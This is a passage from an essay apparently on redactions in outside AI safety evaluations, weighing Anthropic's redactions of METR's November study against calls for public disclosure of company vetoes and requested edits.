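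A stricter rule that made companies justify every edit in public might also lead them to give evaluators fewer documents or raise objections by phone. Anthropic's recent behaviour is some evidence against this, since in 2026 it gave METR deeper access while also letting METR say more about redactions. But Anthropic had publicly committed to outside evaluation, and a less willing company might react differently.

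Judging companies by their number of redactions can be unfair to those that share the most. The November study would rank very poorly by amount of evidence removed, yet METR had seen far more at Anthropic than most evaluators see anywhere. A company that showed its evaluator nothing confidential could easily report no redactions. Readers therefore need to know how much access each evaluator had before they compare redaction counts.

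Anthropic has also defended the November redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. If faster AI development is dangerous, there is a public safety reason to withhold those details as well as a commercial one.

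But his argument is about publishing the evidence, and most items on the disclosure list can be published without it. An evaluator can say that the company held a veto, that the company requested 12 changes or that a regulator has the original without revealing any training method. The objection is stronger against giving the exact location and subject of every cut, because a careful reader might use those details to reconstruct the missing information.

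Others doubt that more public disclosure would help much, because many safety details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. On this view, developers should give qualified auditors deep access and let the public rely on the auditors' conclusions. That reliance makes it more important for the public to know whether the company could change those conclusions before publication.
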